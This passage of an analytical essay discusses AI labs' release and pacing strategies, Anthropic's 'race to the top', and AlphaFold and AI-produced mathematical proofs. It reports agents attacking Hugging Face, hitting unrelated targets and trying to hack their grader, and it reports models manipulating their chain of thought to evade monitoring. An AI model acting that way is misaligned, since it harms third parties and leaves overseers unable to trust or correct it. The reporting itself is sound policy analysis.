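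Jack Clark, another member of the GPT-2 team, later argued more sceptically that well-founded forecasts of AI risk do come true at some point, but that forecasters are poor at judging when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). This is a good argument against basing permanent rules on such forecasts, but a weaker one against a nine-month delay, which did fairly little harm and ended when the evidence became available.

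### Racing, slow institutions and unwilling testers

A release can also speed up the changes society is trying to adapt to. In Mowshowitz's view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of interest and spending, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Competitors may also copy abilities from a released model, and each quick release makes quick releases more normal. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its safety framework so that it might release a model posing "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

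OpenAI's defenders can reply that competitors can copy a lab's work even if it releases no product. More than five groups rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. To avoid encouraging them, OpenAI would have had to hide its results as well. Still, a popular product attracts far more investors than a research paper does, so the objection still largely holds.

Institutions may also be too slow to use the time that gradual release gives them. Solaiman notes that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI spread GPT-2's release over nine months, but in 2026 the general release of GPT-6 Astra came only about two months after that of GPT-5.6. A legislature can hardly study a model in that time, let alone write a law about it.

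Keeping everything secret wouldn't necessarily help, since few legislators prepare for systems they have never seen. But adaptation requires a slower overall pace, and iterative deployment doesn't set one, because many small steps can still add up to rapid change. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always change so little.

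OpenAI's leaders seem to recognise the problem. In June 2026 Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, again called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to IT之家's *奥尔特曼宣布OpenAI进入第三发展阶段* (2026).

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public" in comments to Nolan. OpenAI answers that it tests each model first, with help from outside experts, and widens access gradually. Customers have also chosen to use the product, but the recipient of an AI-written phishing email hasn't, and neither had the owners of the systems that OpenAI's agents broke into.

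In 2023 OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development. So far, officials have had more of a say than the public. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Trump administration before the wide release of GPT-5.6, but did not say what OpenAI had changed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. Such a board wouldn't obtain everyone's consent, but it would prevent the company selling the model from choosing all the testers itself.

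### When to stop releasing

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but he thinks it works well only if developers also use it to learn when to stop. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only tools the model had developed.

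GPT-6 Astra was an early test of this policy. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model that month, with stronger safeguards.

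In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also insisted that developers must continue to build smarter AI. To respect such a limit, a developer would have to recognise it before reaching it, and experience with weaker models might not be enough to show where it lies. Mowshowitz warns that because AI is improving exponentially, developers who respond only to effects they can already observe will inevitably respond too late.

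## The case for competing at the frontier while slowing it

Anthropic has another reason to sell frontier models besides learning from their use. Its leaders believe a careful developer can make the whole industry safer, and will have more influence if it is also one of the most successful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he wanted Anthropic to build it carefully and get the others to do the same. He thinks this can make the total risk lower than it would be without Anthropic.

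In September 2026 he also began to argue that the leading companies, including his own, must slow down. Anthropic is therefore competing to lead AI development while wanting governments to slow it.

### Recruits, customers and published methods

Amodei calls his strategy a *race to the top*, in which one developer adopts a good safety practice and competition pushes the others to match it. He accepts that a race to the bottom is a real danger, with each developer taking less care because waiting would put it behind its competitors.

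Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other companies why. Once a few people have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that competitors can copy and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry.

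Commercial success helps with most of this, because researchers want to work on leading models and rivals notice when they lose customers. It matters least for publishing, since a small laboratory can also publish a good method. But if Anthropic has used a method in a leading product, there is some evidence that it works at that scale.

Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. The mechanism probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. A company that keeps losing recruits might publish longer safety reports, but it is much less likely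 to delay its next model.

Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practice, and is drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the race to superintelligence, especially as Anthropic could set an example from second place.

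RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), defended Anthropic's choice with rough numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then Anthropic would be making a bad bet by stopping alone.

Dearnaley's figures don't include Anthropic's chance of getting there first or the effect of added competition on safety. If Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, its presence raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 65%. But if the added competition also lowers both of Dearnaley's figures by five points, the gain disappears. A race to the top could restore it by raising the figure for rivals, which would help even if Anthropic lost. Nobody has measured these effects, so people who agree about the danger can still reasonably disagree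 about whether Anthropic should compete.

### From "untenable" to necessary

In an earlier essay, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown of AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. But by September 2026, he and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who had backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called this deliberate slowing *pacing*. Under this approach, companies would still train models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

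He gave two reasons for changing course. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had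 happened to it.

Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense then, because he doubts anyone could have used the extra time well. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn a lot from them about alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. He believes that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

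This argument also counts against part of Hassabis's plan, because extra years before capable general models existed might have taught researchers little about controlling them. The argument is a weaker answer to people who wanted governments to have time to prepare. Legislators could have used a pause in 2023 to set up an inspection system or begin talks with China, and Amodei himself says society needs more time to deliberate.

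His September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators embedded in its offices employee-level access, so that they could verify its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

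The plan's timetable is difficult because Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States would therefore have to lengthen its lead or reach an agreement with China. Amodei favours trying both, through chip export controls and safety talks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so an international agreement is probably essential. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China refused, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to it.

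### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei followed his first essay with an outline for American legislation. It has five principles, which Lifland and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quote in some detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
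2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run mandatory tests on frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait.
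5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Unlike Hassabis's tests before release, these rules would apply to a laboratory like SSI as soon as it trained a frontier model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want obeying the new rules to exempt companies from liability for harm.

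Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of the principles. It delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says it wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a model that "advances the frontier" for research on improving later models. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

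Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. In the model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

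A waiting period does more, because it keeps each new model, the best AI researcher available, out of capabilities research for a while. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait as AI progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The group stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. The estimates also measure only the delay in capability. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it will have achieved its stated aim even if progress hardly slows.

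The delay also looks small beside the company's recent acceleration. ABC News reported that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, it would have made more progress over any period longer than twelve weeks than it did in the same length of time a year earlier.

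One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the delay as cover to race ahead, somebody would probably blow the whistle. The embedded evaluators could be a better check, since they can see what the company's researchers and computers are doing during the delay.

### OpenAI's version

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a similar position six days before Amodei's September essay. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", meaning it would hold off training models with ever more computing power. He didn't think any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

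His reasons are more technical than Amodei's. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training in new situations, so they have to watch what it does. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages in training. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

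Pachocki justifies staying in the race in much the same way as Amodei. He explains that OpenAI sought so much computing power because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement to stay there, although he doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. Mowshowitz (2026), summarising the essay in *An Alien Mind*, pointed out that developers can steer progress and have so far largely steered it towards self-improvement. OpenAI's own figures illustrate the tension between its research and Pachocki's doubts. Two days after his essay, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that the company's AI agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

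Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is defence, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. But this argument could justify almost any increase in speed, because each stronger model creates a need for a stronger defence.

OpenAI has some record of holding back. Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before". In August, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn had reported that OpenAI was continuing to pause frontier training because capabilities had advanced faster than expected and its safeguards needed upgrading. Lehane says OpenAI's safety framework requires it to stop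 in such cases. However, OpenAI wrote the framework itself, loosened it in 2025, and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

### The charge that Anthropic is part of the race

The non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors and employees. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

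*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported three charges by the Center. The Center said that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, and that the company had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February 2026 Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety pledge, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

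The February change damages Amodei's case the most. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described the old pledge as a promise to stop building AI if its capabilities exceeded Anthropic's ability to control it. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", the institute reported. Khlaaf also thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors.

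Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run because its alignment and security didn't meet the standard it wanted, which is close to what the old pledge was for. This is evidence that the company can still hold back without a rule. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have chosen none, whereas outsiders could have held it to a written commitment.

The signatories don't agree on an alternative. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, both among the best-known advocates of caution, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. They agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but they don't say in the statement whether the company should stop, slow down or just stop advertising its caution.

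Some critics appeal to AI companies' staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told colleagues and the public that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks people at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further with a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

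Bengio's advice would undo the race to the top, which depends on careful people wanting to work at Anthropic. If they all left, the company would lose expertise and much of its influence over rivals' hiring, but it would keep building models with fewer people inside who might object. Whether leaving helps depends on how much those people can change by staying. One of them, Anthropic's alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, replied to Coxon that the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He considered today's models low-risk but worried about much more capable ones.

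In his November essay, Amodei responds to several of these criticisms. He writes that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks its record supports the strategy overall. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

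### Evidence of lower risk, and rules that bind

Nobody can observe what the AI industry would be like without Anthropic, so any estimate of the company's effect on total risk has to rely on indirect evidence. It would support Amodei's argument if there were dated cases in which rivals adopted a burdensome practice after Anthropic did and said they were doing so to compete for staff or customers. Embedded evaluators are a possible case, since a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry after Anthropic committed to them in September. But the attack on Hugging Face had just given everyone another reason to want outside scrutiny.

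The strategy would look worse if rivals regularly released their own models sooner after Anthropic took the lead, or used its six-week delay to overtake it. Anthropic's share price rose almost 16% on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have thought caution was good for business, or that such a short delay would cost little.

Very little of the pacing plan is binding. Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment, resume general releases or start the delayed training run whenever it likes, although embedded evaluators would make it harder to do any of these secretly. The five principles are proposals. The state laws that OpenAI also supports, in California, New York and Illinois, mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and don't limit how fast a company can improve its models.

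Amodei knows that legislation may come late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Until Congress acts, Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to train. It has said it will extend the current delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January.

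## Would more time in the laboratory have produced more science?

AlphaFold is the main evidence that AI developers could have done more for science by waiting longer to release products. DeepMind built it before ChatGPT existed and made its results free, and in 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Hassabis thinks a slower industry would have produced many more tools like it. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how unusual the problem AlphaFold addressed was.

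### Why protein folding suited AI

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, but for decades this often took a year or more of expensive work for a single protein. Since the 1970s they have also tried to predict the shape from the chain alone.

*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes what Hassabis looks for in a scientific problem before he takes it on. The problem should have too many possible answers to try them all. There should be enough data for a program to learn which answers are plausible, or a simulator that can generate more data. The program also needs a clear objective to guide its search, such as a score to raise or an amount of energy to reduce.

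Protein folding met every condition. An average protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold learned enough from about 150,000 known structures to search only a tiny fraction of those shapes. The objective came from physics, because a protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. There was only just enough data. McDowell reported that Hassabis told his Stanford audience most people had expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for enough structures and the right algorithms.

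Biologists also had a fair way to score the predictions. In CASP, a competition that began in 1994, teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet released, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of experiments, and John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said that it had "largely solved" the problem. He told Scientific American that DeepMind chose protein folding because the company could tell clearly whether it had succeeded (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*).

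Hassabis says that many problems fit his description, and names nuclear fusion, weather, the design of materials and mathematics, but he doesn't estimate how many there are. Weather is a good candidate, since forecasters have decades of measurements and learn within days whether they were right. Cancer is a much worse one, because no database lists which treatment would have worked for each patient, and no program can check a proposed cure in seconds. His remark that there should be 20 AlphaFolds is therefore easier to believe for physics and chemistry than for the cures he most wants.

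Extra years could have helped fill some of these gaps. AI companies could have used the time to pay scientists to build datasets like the one AlphaFold learned from. But most of that work would have taken place at laboratory benches, and governments or companies could have paid for it without delaying general AI.

### What biologists gained

More than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold's 200 million predictions, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries, according to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025). At Stanford, Hassabis said that the 3 million used AlphaFold "pretty much every day", a much stronger claim than the one in his company's written account.

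Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, examined how scientists used AlphaFold 2, drawing on 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They compared work that built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biology and with other recent advances in the field. Researchers who built on it submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than the baseline. A predicted structure can help with experiments by giving experimenters a starting point. These researchers also studied less familiar proteins, though their structures had somewhat lower resolution.

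The effect on their overall output was far smaller. Individual researchers published 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more, about the same as for the other advances. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold 2, yet researchers who adopted it saw no such increase across all their work. They may have used it mostly in projects that were already closer to medicine. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but their results are associations. Ambitious laboratories may adopt new tools sooner.

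AlphaFold thus made one slow step in biology much faster and biologists overall slightly more productive. Twenty tools with effects of this size would have been well worth having, but they would probably not have transformed science unless several removed bottlenecks in the same line of work. Such tools could also create what economists call a *streetlight effect*, in which scientists crowd towards problems that suit AI and neglect others. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson couldn't rule this out for AlphaFold, and the concern would have been greater if the industry had spent ten years building specialised tools.

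### From a structure to a medicine

A drug developer needs to know more than a protein's shape. Researchers have to establish that the protein contributes to the disease and that interfering with it would help. Chemists then need a molecule that binds to the protein, leaves other proteins alone, reaches the right tissue and doesn't poison the patient. Finally, doctors have to test the drug on people, which takes years, and most candidates fail.

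AlphaFold 2 helps with an early part of this. It predicts a single fixed shape for a protein, but many proteins change shape as they work. Moult says that researchers still struggle to predict those changes and how molecules will bind. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how pairs of molecules fit together, including proteins and possible drugs. In a living cell, though, one interaction sets off many others. For more than 20 years, Hassabis has wanted to simulate a whole cell. When he spoke with Manyika, he was still planning the stages, perhaps a single chain of reactions and then a yeast cell.

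Heart disease research shows how much work can remain after AI contributes to a discovery. For decades nobody knew the structure of apolipoprotein B100, the central protein in "bad" cholesterol. AlphaFold 2 helped scientists find its cage-like shape, which Hassabis and colleagues describe as a blueprint for designing preventive treatments, though they don't report a treatment that came from it.

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn this work into medicines. He hopes it will cut drug discovery from years to months, and the cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. Sales of cures for diseases of rich countries would then pay for cures that need not make a profit. In its November 2025 account of AlphaFold's first five years, DeepMind described Isomorphic's drug design software and its ambition to "one day solve all diseases", but named no Isomorphic drug in human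 trials. In June 2026 Hassabis still described faster discovery as a hope. Even if the software designs molecules in weeks, doctors will need years to learn whether those molecules help patients.

The lack of cures so far should not count against AlphaFold, because a drug project that began when the full database appeared in 2022 could easily still be in trials, or not have reached them. The same timing weakens Hassabis's suggestion that developers might have cured cancer if they had left AI in the laboratory. Even if DeepMind had finished another system as useful as AlphaFold in 2023, few patients could have benefited by now. His plan needed most of the ten or twenty years he allowed for it.

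### DeepMind's science after ChatGPT

The tools DeepMind has released since November 2022 give little sign of the fall in output we would expect if commercial pressure had badly damaged its science. AlphaMissense (2023) and AlphaGenome (2025) help researchers judge which genetic mutations cause disease. In 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins that bind to chosen targets, including some involved in cancer.

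In 2025 DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to search for better solutions to mathematical and computing problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 mathematics problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that it slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert working on any one of the problems might have got the same result, so AlphaEvolve's main strength was the range of problems it could handle. By May 2026 a team that included DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had combined a language model with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

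A list of tools doesn't show what DeepMind would have built with the people and computers it moved to chatbots. Hassabis, who is in the best position to know, thinks it should have built far more. The later tools may also matter less than AlphaFold 2, which solved a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. The record suggests that DeepMind's science didn't collapse, but it could still have lost a great deal that outsiders can't see.

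The company has now broken up the AlphaFold team. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that some members had left and others had moved to Isomorphic or to other work at Google. Jumper had announced in June that he was joining Anthropic. Google also announced that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because AlphaFold brought in little money. Two months earlier he had praised Google's executives for agreeing to it so easily. Both accounts could be true, since executives who approved at first may have minded more once they were spending heavily to compete.

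Outside biologists were fairly relaxed about the breakup. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose research helped make AlphaFold possible, asked why anyone would keep working on a finished project. Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3, whose code DeepMind first withheld and later released. The breakup may be normal for a research laboratory when a project ends, so it is only weak evidence that selling products has displaced science.

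DeepMind's methods have changed more clearly than its output. AlphaFold 2 was a specialised system, but AlphaEvolve and the Erdős work depend on general language models, whose development Hassabis's plan would have slowed.

### What general models did for mathematics

In 2026 general models solved problems that mathematicians had thought were decades away from being solved. One of the first was the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs that are exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than *n*. In symbols, it is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

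In May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with so small a δ, the new arrangements eventually beat the old ones by any factor, because δ doesn't shrink as *n* grows. The proof used deep results from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had expected to help with a problem about points on a plane.

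OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes".

Larger results followed in the autumn. OpenAI produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September by running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came in October.

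Later that month OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of theoretical computer science. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), described how OpenAI's proof left many results that depended on the hypothesis without support, and how researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic presented its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core of it without human input.

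The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that controls how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In August, according to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by 19 October AI had also proved a weaker version of the whole hypothesis, and that human experts had worked through the proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a more general form of it.

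Alpöge contributed to the proof himself. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he brought together two quite different ideas and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the discovery begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce competitors, but here they behaved a little like the cooperating scientists in Hassabis's CERN.

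The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several programs to confirm every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). People can't yet read it. Alpöge's attempt at an ordinary written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, so mathematicians can still use it, much as biologists use AlphaFold's structures without following its calculations.

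### What the proofs imply for each side

These results make a ten-year delay look more harmful to science. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected it in about 2035. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reported that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed about 2050. Under Hassabis's plan, mathematicians would probably have had to wait many more years for the proof. They might have built specialised mathematical systems in the meantime, but AlphaEvolve's small improvements are modest compared with what general models did a year later.

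The results give much weaker support to the argument that developers must release their models. Customers couldn't use the model behind the unit distance proof, and the October and November results also came from internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mathematics gained because the companies published proofs. A laboratory with no customers could have done the same if it had been able to afford such a model. Running one on a famous problem costs a few million dollars, which many governments could afford. Building one costs vastly more, and both companies raised that money as businesses with products to sell.

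Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. It has an endless number of possible proofs, centuries of written work to learn from, and a proof checker, Lean, that accepts only valid steps. Hassabis looks for these features in a problem, so general models have done best on the same kind of problem that suited AlphaFold. OpenAI expects the same reasoning skills to help in biology and medicine, and they may well do so. But no program can check a medicine the way Lean checks a proof. An AI can propose many treatments quickly, but doctors will still need years to find out which of them work.

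The practical benefits differ too. Millions of biologists have looked up AlphaFold's structures for their own experiments. The Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and don't behave exactly as the equations describe. Pure mathematics often becomes useful much later, but someone who wants AI to cure diseases could accept all of the 2026 proofs and still reasonably say that none of them is the kind of science they wanted.

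### The effect on young mathematicians

Fast progress can also damage the research community that has to understand it. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected anonymous answers from 268 mathematics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said it had risen.

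Romero (2026) also reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. About 76% thought it would be harder to get a permanent post, and 7% thought it would be easier. More than half disliked using AI for research, but many felt they couldn't stop. DeepTech reports that over 60% of those who use AI in their research pay for subscriptions themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month, a good part of a student's income, partly because they fear falling behind.

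The survey may overstate mathematicians' pessimism. It began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also asked about intentions, and some of those who are thinking of leaving will stay. In August, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* had described interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, many of whom were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work. But the survey may also understate current pessimism, because almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and the Riemann hypothesis had not yet been proved.

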